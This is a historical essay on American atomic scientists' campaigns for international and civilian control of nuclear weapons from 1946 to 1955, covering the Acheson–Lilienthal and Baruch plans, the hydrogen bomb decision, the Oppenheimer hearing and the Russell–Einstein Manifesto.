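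In March Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with the right to see everything that came before the commission. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington in response and found that General Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, favoured limits on the military's role. With Eisenhower's support, Hogness persuaded Vandenberg to confine the board to military applications.

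The scientists did much worse on secrecy. In April, legislators changed the title of the section on information from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The first draft had made atomic information open by default, but the new version restricted it unless the commission released it. The House added 71 amendments before passing the bill by 265 votes to 79. A joint committee then removed the seats the House had given to military men but kept wide powers for the FBI and a possible death sentence for deliberate leaks. Truman signed the act on 1 August.

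The scientists got civilian control and kept a treaty possible, but the act's secrecy rules were harsher than those in the bill they had defeated. The act also ended nuclear collaboration with Britain, although Roosevelt had promised Churchill at Hyde Park that it would continue. Most American policymakers had never heard of that promise.

The fight over civilian control at home also drew American scientists' attention away from international control, which most of them cared about more. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that in 1946 the scientists put far more energy and thought into the domestic issue than into analysing their country's plans for international control.

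### How the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have worked

In January 1946 Byrnes, by now Secretary of State, asked a committee under Acheson to work out what controls the United States should seek. Bush, Conant and Groves were members. The committee gave the job to five consultants: Oppenheimer, three business executives and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company.

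The consultants first considered inspection, which most people favoured, and judged it hopeless if governments ran the nuclear plants (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*). A country making nuclear fuel for power stations takes many of the same steps as a country making bombs, so inspectors would have to find out what the operators secretly intended. One large uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Able scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research of their own would not know to look for new kinds of factory.

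They proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium can be turned into an explosive once a country has some uranium. The Authority would also run the mines and refineries, the plants that separate out the explosive form of uranium, and the reactors that make plutonium. Only the Authority would do research on atomic explosives.

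This would have made cheating much easier to recognise. An inspector who found a national uranium mine would not have had to prove that the ore was going into bombs, because only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". A country that wanted a useful number of weapons would also have needed a long chain of illegal installations, and they thought it could not hide them all.

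Governments and companies could carry out any activity classed as safe, in some cases under licence. These activities included using radioactive tracers in medicine and research, building small research reactors, and eventually running power stations on "denatured" fuel, which was mixed with another form of the same element so that it could no longer explode but could still power a reactor. The consultants estimated that a country which diverted the fuel from one such power station would need two or three years to make a few bombs from it. They expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as knowledge grew, and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it.

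The consultants accepted that no international guard could stop a government's army from seizing the Authority's plants in its own country. They wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a seizure would be an unmistakable sign of warlike intent and would leave the other powers with similar plants of their own. After that warning, the other powers would have to decide for themselves whether to arm or fight.

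The United States could have kept making bombs when talks began, and even when the Authority opened. It would have handed over knowledge and plants in stages, and the consultants left the timetable to the negotiators. Acheson's committee thought that the information needed for the first talks might save a capable rival as much as one of the five years it would otherwise need to build a bomb.

Oppenheimer supplied much of this. He opened the work with a two-day course in nuclear physics for the officials and led the drafting. The consultants wrote that they had started far apart and with no preconceived plan. According to Drueding, however, Oppenheimer had already outlined his scheme to the scientists at Los Alamos, and he talked the board out of offering a range of options and into recommending his alone. A single persuasive expert among laymen can produce both impressions. Oppenheimer had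 both expert authority and insider access, a combination Bohr had never had, and it let him bring many of the movement's ideas into a State Department document.

Denaturing was the report's weak point. The State Department published the report on 28 March, and by 9 April public doubts about denaturing had led Groves to convene a group of project scientists to examine the idea, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The group, which included Oppenheimer, thought denaturing would help but warned against relying on it to delay a violator by even a year, unless it was reasonably certain that no plant for reversing the process existed. Zaidi and Dafoe think the hope placed in denaturing was misguided, and that people could plausibly have seen this at the time.

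Even so, the Federation's members promoted the plan enthusiastically. William Higinbotham, who chaired the Los Alamos association, recalled that they "clasped the new bible in [their] hands and went out to ring doorbells".

### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

The day before the consultants' report reached the State Department, Truman and Byrnes chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present American policy to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. They wanted someone Congress and conservatives would accept. Oppenheimer told Higinbotham, "We're lost." Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for other people's plans and insisted on his own.

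Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946 in a speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces. He kept the Authority and its monopoly of dangerous work, but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. His main addition was "immediate, swift, and sure" punishment for violators. Each of the five great powers could veto Security Council action, and Baruch insisted that none should be able to use its veto to protect a violator. He reasoned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, leaving little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the control system was working.

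Several critics thought the veto was the wrong thing to fight over. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, up to declaring war, regardless of the voting rules. Baruch also made it hard for himself to back down by emphasizing the veto so much in public.

Zaidi and Dafoe see a deeper problem in the order of the stages. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a uranium survey before the Americans gave up anything comparable, so the United States could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. The criticism of Baruch's plan is fair, but much of it applies to the scientists' own version, in which Barnard and colleagues also put the survey and control of raw materials first and left the end of American bomb-making to a later stage.

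Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal five days after Baruch's speech. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. This would have disarmed the only country with bombs before anyone had set up a way to check on the others. Historians generally think the Soviet government made the proposal as propaganda and did not expect the Americans to accept it.

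In July the United States began testing bombs on a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The tests made the United States look unlikely to give up the weapon. They also hurt the movement at home, because the first bomb immediately sank only two of 73 ships and newspapers concluded that the scientists had exaggerated.

The only agreement that year came from a technical committee of scientists, including a Soviet member, which reported on 26 September that it saw no scientific barrier to effective control. The committee added that it had not considered whether control was politically feasible. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan. Peter Kihss (1946) reported for the *New York Herald Tribune* that ten countries voted in favour and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Gromyko again objected to the loss of the veto. Since the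 Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, its abstention was enough to stop it. After more than a year of further talks, the commission declared a deadlock in the spring of 1948.

### Could better advocacy have saved it?

Baruch is the easiest person to blame for the deadlock. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he and his team thought the United States could not safely offer more, and they preferred no agreement to a weaker one because failure would leave their country ahead. If that was the main reason for the deadlock, the scientists made a serious mistake in March 1946 by making no public comment on his appointment, lobbying the public for the report, and leaving the politics to Oppenheimer.

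A better explanation for the failure of international control is that Stalin wanted his own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and Molotov, the foreign minister, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

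American support was also weaker than it appeared. The army was demobilising, and officials wanted the bomb to counter Soviet troops in Europe. Many were not very worried about an arms race because they expected to stay ahead. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. The scientists correctly said a few years, but Groves could always suggest that he knew something they did not. Part of his confidence came from an effort to buy up the world's uranium. Because the effort was secret, outsiders could not point out its flaws. Groves's access to secrets counted for more than the scientists' expertise, and Truman believed that the American monopoly would last a long time.

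Even if both governments had been willing to accept international control, they would have struggled to agree on inspections, because inspectors with enough freedom to satisfy the Americans that there was no hidden bomb project would also have seen much else that the Soviet Union wanted to hide from a stronger rival.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that clearer or better informed policymaking would have changed the result. Only much larger differences might have changed it, such as Stalin dying in 1945, military parity between the United States and the Soviet Union, or leaders who feared an arms race far more. They acknowledge that this is a single case and that historians know less about the Soviet side.

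Their argument is convincing mainly because of Stalin, since one unwilling government was enough to prevent a treaty. But the last item on their list, greater fear of an arms race among leaders, was what the scientists were trying to bring about. They had some success in Washington, though they could not campaign in Moscow at all. Zaidi and Dafoe report that domestic pressure pushed Truman to commit himself to international control in late 1945, before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. Within a year of Hiroshima the United States had formally offered to place its atomic plants under an international body, which would have seemed far-fetched when Bohr met Roosevelt.

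Better advocacy might have produced a fairer American offer, and perhaps one that Stalin would have found more embarrassing to refuse, but it seems very unlikely that it could have produced a treaty. Oppenheimer himself had given up by mid-1947, when he went to Baruch's successor and asked him to withdraw the United States from the talks.

### Einstein's committee and world government

No scientist was better known than Albert Einstein, though he had not worked on the bomb. In 1946 he became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money for the movement by telegram and letter. In its first appeal, the committee asked for $200,000 to tell the public that "a new type of thinking is essential if mankind is to survive". Einstein wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* that anyone who learned a few facts could understand the danger, and that the scientists must carry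 those facts to the village square.

The new thinking Einstein had in mind went well beyond the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. He believed that sovereign states with their own armies would eventually go to war, and that a country at war would not respect a ban on its most powerful weapon. He therefore wanted a world government with power over all military matters, founded by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. He admitted that such a government might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more. In 1947 he suggested that if the Soviet Union refused to join, other countries should start without it and keep membership open to it.

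Einstein had a point about wartime, and Baruch conceded much of it in his speech when he called the elimination of war the real solution. But the Soviet government would not admit uranium inspectors, so it was not going to hand over its army to a world government. State Department officials dismissed the idea as naive, and joked that the man who had popularised the fourth dimension could think about world government in only two dimensions. George Kennan, the diplomat whose telegram from Moscow had hardened American policy, had also met members of the scientists' movement in 1946 and found them as innocent politically "as six-year-old maidens".

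Four members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, including its president, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, answered Einstein in an open letter in a Moscow magazine in November 1947. They wrote that a world government would be a cover for American business to dominate other countries, and that the Soviet people had fought too hard for their independence to surrender it. Einstein replied in the Bulletin early in 1948 that he was sympathetic to socialism, but he criticized the four for condemning anarchy in economic life while defending it between states.

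The exchange was a poor substitute for the contact between scientists that Bohr had hoped for in 1944. The four could not have published a letter that Stalin's government disliked, so readers could not tell what they privately thought.

American opinion was not moving towards Einstein's position either. By October 1947, about 60 per cent of respondents in one survey wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity. In another poll that year, most respondents thought the bomb made war less likely, yet were willing to start an atomic war. The movement had taught that there was no defence against the bomb, and many people seem to have concluded that the United States needed a large stock of them.

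The scientists' foreign contacts and left-leaning politics made them easy to attack. In early 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard under a law that bars private citizens from negotiating with foreign governments, because he had published an open letter to Stalin in the Bulletin. In March the House Un-American Activities Committee called Edward Condon, a physicist who had worked with McMahon on the 1946 act, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Nobody ever found him guilty of anything, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career. In 1950 the FBI began investigating Einstein, and its file on him eventually ran to more than 1,500 pages.

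The movement had also started to police itself. In the summer of 1946 the National Committee on Atomic Information dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher. Its executive committee denied that the dismissal was political, but Drueding found from FBI documents that the executive committee's members wanted to remove any possible communist influence. In later memos, members were told to separate their political opinions from scientific fact in their statements, as their critics had demanded in 1945.

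## The hydrogen bomb decision and the Oppenheimer hearing, 1949 to 1954

While the scientists' movement was losing public support, the government still listened to some senior physicists. The McMahon Act had given the new Atomic Energy Commission a panel of nine outside advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whose members elected Oppenheimer chairman in 1947. With international control out of reach, he had concluded that the commission's main job was to provide "atomic weapons and good atomic weapons and many atomic weapons" (quoted in Borghi, 2019, *Political Authority or Atomic Celebrity?*). McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the committee's advice on technical matters had almost always been decisive.

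The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 came roughly three years earlier than Los Alamos had expected. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, called for an intensive effort to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, on the scale of the Manhattan Project if necessary. The commission asked its advisers for their opinion, and eight of the nine met in Washington at the end of the month.

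### The General Advisory Committee's report

Several of the eight had already changed their minds about the Super at least once. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Oppenheimer and Fermi recommended work on it during the war, turned against it in late 1945 and backed it again from 1947. In a letter of 21 October 1949 to James Conant, the president of Harvard, Oppenheimer still said it "would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", though he saw dangers in relying on it to save the country. Conant had told him that the bomb would be built "over my dead body".

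On the Saturday of the meeting, Conant opposed the Super on moral grounds, while Fermi and Isidor Rabi, a Columbia physicist, thought the work had to go ahead. By Sunday nobody present would endorse a high-priority programme. David Lilienthal, now the commission's chairman, believed the committee might well have favoured the bomb had it not been for Conant. Oppenheimer later recalled Conant saying that a firm stand would win the approval of churches and other groups.

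The members agreed on the technical part of the report. The General Advisory Committee (1949) described a design that would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap heavy form of hydrogen. It would almost certainly also need tritium, a much scarcer form that ignites more easily. The only way to find out whether a design worked was to build and explode one, and that might take many attempts. The committee still gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years, so it did not oppose the bomb on the grounds that it was impossible.

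Once the ignition problem was solved, the designers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding deuterium. An aircraft could probably carry a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as the existing ones, and a ship could carry something far larger. But the area a blast destroys grows only as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy would devastate about 100 times the area. In December, Lee DuBridge, a committee member and the president of Caltech, compared the Super with fission bombs. He thought thirty fission bombs could match one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would use material and reactor time that could otherwise produce about eight fission bombs. Allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed.

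The members opposed the hydrogen bomb but still wanted a large nuclear arsenal. In the report, they also recommended studying how to produce more fissionable material, stepping up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and developing a "booster", a fission bomb strengthened with a little fusion fuel.

Six members of the General Advisory Committee, including Conant and Oppenheimer, signed a majority annex calling for an unconditional commitment not to build the hydrogen bomb, which they wrote "should never be produced". They argued mainly on moral grounds that using such a bomb would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and that it "might become a weapon of genocide". On strategic grounds, they added that American possession of the bomb would turn world opinion against the United States, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet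 Union ever used a hydrogen bomb. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example and so limit "the totality of war".

Conant and Oppenheimer's hope that the Soviet Union would follow an American example of restraint was the easiest part of their case to attack. Dean Acheson, by now Secretary of State, could not see how anyone would persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example, and Bundy found that neither man ever gave solid reasons for expecting it. But their argument about retaliation did not depend on Soviet restraint, and they might have done better to put that argument first.

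Fermi and Rabi used harsher moral language in a separate annex. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and said the president should tell the world that starting to develop it was wrong on "fundamental ethical principles". But their proposal was the more practical of the two. The United States would invite other countries to pledge not to build the weapon. If one of them cheated, it would eventually have to test its bomb, and American instruments would very probably detect the test, as they had just detected the Soviet atomic explosion. The United States could then retaliate, if it had to, with the atomic bombs it already had.

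Such a pledge needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, so it avoided one of the main obstacles to the Baruch Plan. Bundy considers it effectively a ban on thermonuclear tests, and thinks the United States may have missed a great opportunity. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to develop the idea. Someone at a State Department planning meeting suggested a "two-year vacation" from work on the super-bomb, but no detailed proposal reached Truman. Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have agreed, and the little evidence from the Soviet side shows no hesitation about building the weapon.

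The two annexes also disagreed about whether the United States could safely do without the Super if the Soviet Union built one. Galison and Bernstein point out that the majority thought it could, while Fermi and Rabi's condition implied that it could not. Neither group explained its view, and a president reading both would have had no help with the question that worried him most.

### The case for the bomb

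Edward Teller, who had worked on the Super at Los Alamos through much of the war, was already campaigning for it. He wrote that if the Russians demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless". Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez were campaigning too, and in October they told members of Congress that for the first time they feared America might lose a war. Most of the advisers went home after their meeting, and Rabi later regretted that they had left the lobbying to the Super's supporters.

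Senator McMahon, who had sponsored the scientists' bill in 1946, was now their most forceful critic. In a letter to Truman on 21 November, he accused them of inconsistency. He argued that there was no reason to single out the Super if it could do no more than existing bombs, and that it would be militarily decisive if it was far more destructive. He also saw no moral difference between one explosion that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 fission bombs that did the same, and he reminded Truman of the Allied air raids on Hamburg and Tokyo.

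The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it looks, because the committee's moral and military objections had the same basis. It thought the Super was too big for most military targets and therefore mainly useful for destroying cities, which would make it both morally worse and of doubtful military value. McMahon's moral argument was harder for the committee to answer because it was recommending more atomic bombs. DuBridge replied that one need not call the atomic bomb moral and the Super immoral, since a great step towards more terrible weapons would worsen America's moral position, whatever it was.

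In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Strauss used the scientists' own earlier advice against them. He quoted the 1945 panel's recommendation of thermonuclear reactions as one of the most important subjects for research. Oppenheimer and Fermi had both served on that panel. Strauss doubted that "a government of atheists" would give up the weapon on moral grounds. The commission had told Truman that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but Strauss reported that later studies put the number at many hundreds.

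The commissioners had divided three to two against developing the bomb at that time. Their memorandum, Lilienthal (1949), *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, warned that an all-out programme needed the support of the scientific community, which the government probably could not get unless leading scientists agreed with the policy. This suggested that scientists might stop the bomb if enough of them refused to work on it. Teller was trying to recruit Hans Bethe, who refused after a long talk with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what would be left of the world after a war with hydrogen bombs. But most physicists at Los Alamos wanted to go ahead, and Bethe joined the work after the Korean War began.

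### Truman's decision

Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, to advise him. Johnson wanted the bomb and Lilienthal did not, so Acheson had the deciding vote. He talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but rejected their advice. He later said that the American people would not have tolerated a delay in nuclear research.

On 13 January 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, answered the scientists in a paper. They denied that they meant to destroy large cities as an end in itself. They argued that war itself was immoral and that it was folly to rank its weapons by morality. They also said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the Super. Within a week, Truman told Acheson that the paper made sense.

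The three advisers met Truman on 31 January for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. They nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. In the milder *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said he had directed the commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

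Galison and Bernstein think the decision was virtually inevitable, given Truman's own inclinations, his trust in Acheson and his worries about Congress and public opinion. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 per cent supported building the bomb and 18 per cent opposed it, but about half would have preferred the government to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first. Fermi and Rabi had proposed something similar, but the public had never heard of it. In November Truman had forbidden government employees and advisers to speak publicly about the Super, and the committee's members had obeyed. Several of them later blamed secrecy for their defeat. They may have been partly right, though Congress and the Joint Chiefs would still have opposed them in an open debate.

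The physicist Herbert York, who later ran a laboratory that designed hydrogen bombs, concluded long afterwards that the committee had been basically right. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, which followed the release of the committee's secret report, York compared the American and Soviet test programmes and found that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still caught up in time. Bundy accepts this technical judgement but doubts that any president could have survived the political damage of being second.

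Lilienthal took the news to the advisers and compared the meeting to "a funeral party". Some asked whether they should resign, and he persuaded them not to. Three days later, twelve physicists, including Bethe, publicly urged the United States to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. On 12 February, Einstein, Bethe and Oppenheimer appeared on Eleanor Roosevelt's television programme. Oppenheimer attacked secrecy but did not directly criticise the decision. Truman watched the programme and told Lilienthal that the country needed men of great intellect but had to balance them with other kinds of people.

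### Gilpin's three schools

Robert Gilpin's division of the scientists into three schools helps explain this fight. The Federation of American Scientists counts Linus Pauling and Philip Morrison in the control school, which Gilpin traces back to the Franck Report. The advisers who opposed the Super favoured finite containment, which meant accepting atomic bombs but rejecting ever more powerful weapons. They still had some hope for control, and they thought declining to build the Super would show that America sincerely wanted to end the arms race.

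Teller and Lawrence belonged to the school of infinite containment. They argued that arms control could work only in a completely open world, and that the United States had to stay ahead until its political conflict with the Soviet Union was settled. Many in this school also wanted to declassify nuclear secrets under the right conditions, so it is misleading to see them simply as the military's scientists.

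The schools classify the arguments better than the people, because some scientists changed their positions. In September 1945 Arthur Compton wrote that he, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the human disaster that using the Super would cause. By 1949 Compton and Lawrence both wanted to build it.

Because the scientists disagreed, all of them lost some authority. The commissioners told Truman that several scientists had become "missionaries" for the bomb and that equally distinguished people disagreed. Truman could not simply defer to the experts, and he based his decision on the political question of whether the Russians could build the bomb. The disagreement also weakened the scientists' moral authority. Oppenheimer and Conant could speak from conscience, but so could Strauss, who thought the nation's advisers had a duty to keep it as well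 armed as its enemies.

### The Teller–Ulam design

In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way to make the hydrogen bomb work. Earlier designs relied on heating the fusion fuel to ignite it, but the fuel lost heat too fast. In the new design, radiation from a fission bomb compressed fuel held in a separate part of the weapon, which made it burn far more readily. The United States tested a bomb of this kind in November 1952, and the Soviet Union carried out its own thermonuclear test less than a year later.

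Oppenheimer said that he did not use his influence to slow the work once the design had shown that the bomb was feasible. "When you see something that is technically sweet," he said at his 1954 hearing, "you go ahead and do it." This is hard to reconcile with the majority annex, in which he had objected above all to what the bomb would do to civilians. A better design removed the technical objections but not the moral one. Roger Robb, the lawyer who led the questioning, raised the same difficulty. In an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said that the committee had not meant its opposition to be permanent. Robb then read him the sentence saying that the bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer conceded that the annex had opposed the whole programme.

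Vannevar Bush was more consistent. In early 1952 he tried to persuade Acheson that the coming American test would destroy the last chance of a ban, but by then the programme had too much support to stop.

### The hearing

In November 1953 William Borden, who had been McMahon's chief aide on the atomic energy committee, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Strauss, now chairman of the commission, gave Oppenheimer the chance to resign quietly, but he asked for a hearing instead.

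Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned his Communist friends and relatives before and during the war. The most damaging was that in 1943 he had given security officers a false account of how a friend, Haakon Chevalier, had approached him about passing information to the Soviet Union. The commission had known most of this when it cleared him in 1947. The new charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb even after Truman approved it, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it. According to the letter of charges, which Borghi quotes, he was the "most experienced, most powerful, and most effective" of the bomb's opponents, and his opposition had slowed its development.

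A three-man board heard the case behind closed doors in April and May 1954. Bush and Conant condemned the hydrogen bomb charge. Teller testified that he assumed Oppenheimer was loyal, but that he would personally feel "more secure" if public matters were in other hands. Bundy calls this testimony "craftily dishonorable", and many physicists shunned Teller for years.

The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. Gordon Gray, its chairman, set aside the charge that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb, but then argued that an adviser on such matters must sincerely believe that the country needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". That came close to reinstating the charge, because no supporter of finite containment could have met the standard. Bundy adds that Eisenhower would have failed it too. Ward Evans,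 a chemist and the only scientist on the board, dissented.

On 29 June the commission upheld the result by four votes to one. The majority based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations, and dropped his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as a reason. Henry Smyth, the physicist who had written the official history of the Manhattan Project, dissented.

The Energy Department, which inherited the commission's records and responsibilities, annulled the 1954 decision on 16 December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, Granholm (2022) said the decision came from a "flawed process" that had broken the commission's own rules.

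### What dissent cost other scientists

Einstein had no clearance to lose, since the army had refused him one in 1940. The FBI began investigating him the day after Eleanor Roosevelt's broadcast. Agents looked for Communist connections until he died in 1955, but he kept his post at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and went on speaking. His fame and secure job gave him protection that few other scientists could count on.

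Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's younger brother and also a physicist, had neither. He had helped write the Los Alamos scientists' first statement on the dangers of an arms race in 1945. In 1949 he admitted to a congressional committee that he had once belonged to the Communist Party, which he had earlier denied, and he lost his job at the University of Minnesota. He spent most of the next decade raising cattle in Colorado. The committee was interested in his party membership and had little interest in his views on the bomb, but a young scientist with a left-wing past could easily conclude it was safer not to attract attention.

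Von Hippel reports that scientists who favoured arms control agreements with the Soviet Union came under heavy surveillance after Klaus Fuchs, a former Los Alamos physicist, confessed in 1950 to spying for the Soviets. The FBI's files on the Federation of American Scientists grew while the organisation declined, and it did not recover until 1970. Conant kept his position but, by some accounts, lost the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences because of his stand on the Super.

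The sociologist Charles Thorpe argues that scientific advisers learned from the Oppenheimer hearing to keep to technical questions and leave moral and political judgement to their employers. The historian Jessica Wang dates much of the damage to the late 1940s, when loyalty investigations pushed the Federation away from public campaigning and towards quiet help for individual scientists. Her dating fits the evidence better, since the movement was weak well before 1954. The hearing extended the danger to senior scientists, who had assumed that their usefulness to the government would protect them. Some scientists still spoke out, and three years later Pauling's petition gathered 11,000 signatures.

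### Did Oppenheimer still have influence to lose?

Kimball (2023), in *'Oppenheimer', the bomb, and arms control, then and now*, presents Oppenheimer and his colleagues as victims of the Cold War security apparatus. The commission's behaviour suggests that his enemies thought he mattered. Strauss could have ended his access by letting his consulting contract expire on 30 June 1954, the day after the vote. A hearing was worth the trouble only to someone who also wanted to destroy his standing.

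Oppenheimer had given his enemies some reason to worry about his influence. Borghi credits him with a large part in persuading the army and the Truman administration to adopt small nuclear weapons for use on the battlefield. The physicist Freeman Dyson called the thousands of such weapons later stationed in Europe "a monument to Oppenheimer's rhetoric skills". The air force resented him for this work and for his support of air defence, since both competed with its bombers for money and nuclear material. The influence his enemies feared came from his technical knowledge and military contacts and had little to do with moral authority. He had used much of that influence to promote nuclear weapons.

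Another nuclear policy expert, writing in the same Bulletin series as Kimball, argued that Oppenheimer lacked the temperament to confront political and military leaders. Oppenheimer's conduct supports that view. In the autumn of 1949 he gave up his plan to appeal to Truman in person after Acheson turned him down. He obeyed the order not to discuss the bomb and stayed on as chairman until 1952. In February 1950 he approved NSC-68, a secret plan for a large military build-up that included the hydrogen bomb. Three-quarters of Americans supported the decision to build the bomb, so a public resignation would probably not have changed it, but they would have learned that the government's chief scientific adviser thought the bomb was wrong.

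Oppenheimer was therefore still influential enough to be worth attacking in 1954, but he had done little to win supporters outside the government who could defend him or continue his argument. In the thirteen years before his death, he took almost no part in campaigns against nuclear weapons, although he no longer had a clearance to protect.

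## Fallout, the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the test ban, 1954 to 1963

### Castle Bravo

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll under the code name Castle Bravo. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, and the wind carried the radioactive dust, or fallout, in a direction nobody had predicted. Some of it landed on the inhabited atoll of Rongelap. According to von Hippel, the islanders escaped lethal doses because they lived at the southern end, where the fallout was a tenth as heavy as in the north, and because the Americans evacuated them in time. Many of the children later developed thyroid tumours. The US government kept this quiet, but it could not hide what had happened to the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat that was also hit by the fallout. Its crew returned home with radiation sickness, and one of them died.

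Until then, scientists who opposed the bomb had mostly warned about a future war, but fallout was already doing harm in peacetime, and not only near the test sites. Roughly half the radioactivity from the largest American and Soviet tests rose into the stratosphere and then fell over the whole world. This fallout included strontium-90, which the body absorbs much as it absorbs calcium, so it collects in bones and teeth. Chemists could measure it there, and parents could object to its presence in their children's bodies whatever they thought of the Soviet Union.

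Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos ten years earlier, analysed the fallout that had landed on the boat. He found too much of it for a bomb that got nearly all its energy from fusion, and deduced that Bravo had a third stage, in which neutrons from the fusion fuel split more uranium. Rotblat (2001) recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that the American authorities were trying to conceal this. Gronlund (2023) writes in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* that newspapers covered his findings widely, which added to the public anger.

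Secrecy had protected Groves from his critics in the 1940s, but it was much less effective against critics of fallout, because any competent laboratory could collect a sample and test it.

### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

Rotblat shared his results with Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and mathematician, whom he had met on a BBC television programme about the Bikini test. Russell was in his eighties and had defended Western Cold War policy in the late 1940s. In December 1954 he gave a radio talk called "Man's Peril", and the response encouraged him to ask eminent scientists from different countries and with different politics to sign a joint warning.

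Russell wrote first to Albert Einstein, whose campaign for world government had made no progress. Einstein agreed at once and asked Russell to draft the text. On 18 April 1955 Russell was flying from Rome to Paris when the captain announced that Einstein had died. Russell thought the project was over, but at his hotel he found a letter with Einstein's signature.

Russell began the statement, reproduced in Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), by asking readers to set aside their feelings about communism and think of themselves as members of a species that might die out. He wrote that most people still pictured nuclear war as the loss of some great cities, from which the world might recover in a few centuries, but that the Bikini test had shown the danger was wider. A bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima could spread radioactive dust over an unknown distance.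 A war fought with many such bombs might kill everyone, though he admitted that no expert called this certain.

Russell did not think banning the weapons would solve the problem. He expected both sides to start making hydrogen bombs again once a war broke out, whatever they had promised, since a side that held back would lose. He concluded that mankind had to give up war itself. He still welcomed a ban as a first step, because any agreement between East and West would reduce tension and each side would have less reason to fear a sudden attack. The manifesto ended with a resolution urging governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes.

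Russell wrote that experts' views did not seem to depend on their politics, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". This looks doubtful, because Edward Teller knew as much about hydrogen bombs as almost anyone and thought the danger was having too few of them.

Eleven people signed, nine of them Nobel laureates. Russell wanted signers from both left and right and largely got that balance, but the list was much less balanced between the blocs. No Soviet scientist signed, and the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld was the only signer from a communist country. Footnotes recorded reservations from two signers. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and declared Communist, wanted to renounce war only "as a means of settling differences between States", which presumably left room for revolutions. The American geneticist Hermann Muller insisted that any disarmament be balanced and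 cover all weapons, presumably because the Soviet Union had the larger army.

Russell booked a small room in London for the manifesto's launch on 9 July 1955 but filled the largest hall in the building. He asked Rotblat, the only signer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, to take the chair in case reporters asked technical questions. Hundreds of letters of support followed, but McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* also mentions hostile responses, some from scientists who had refused to sign.

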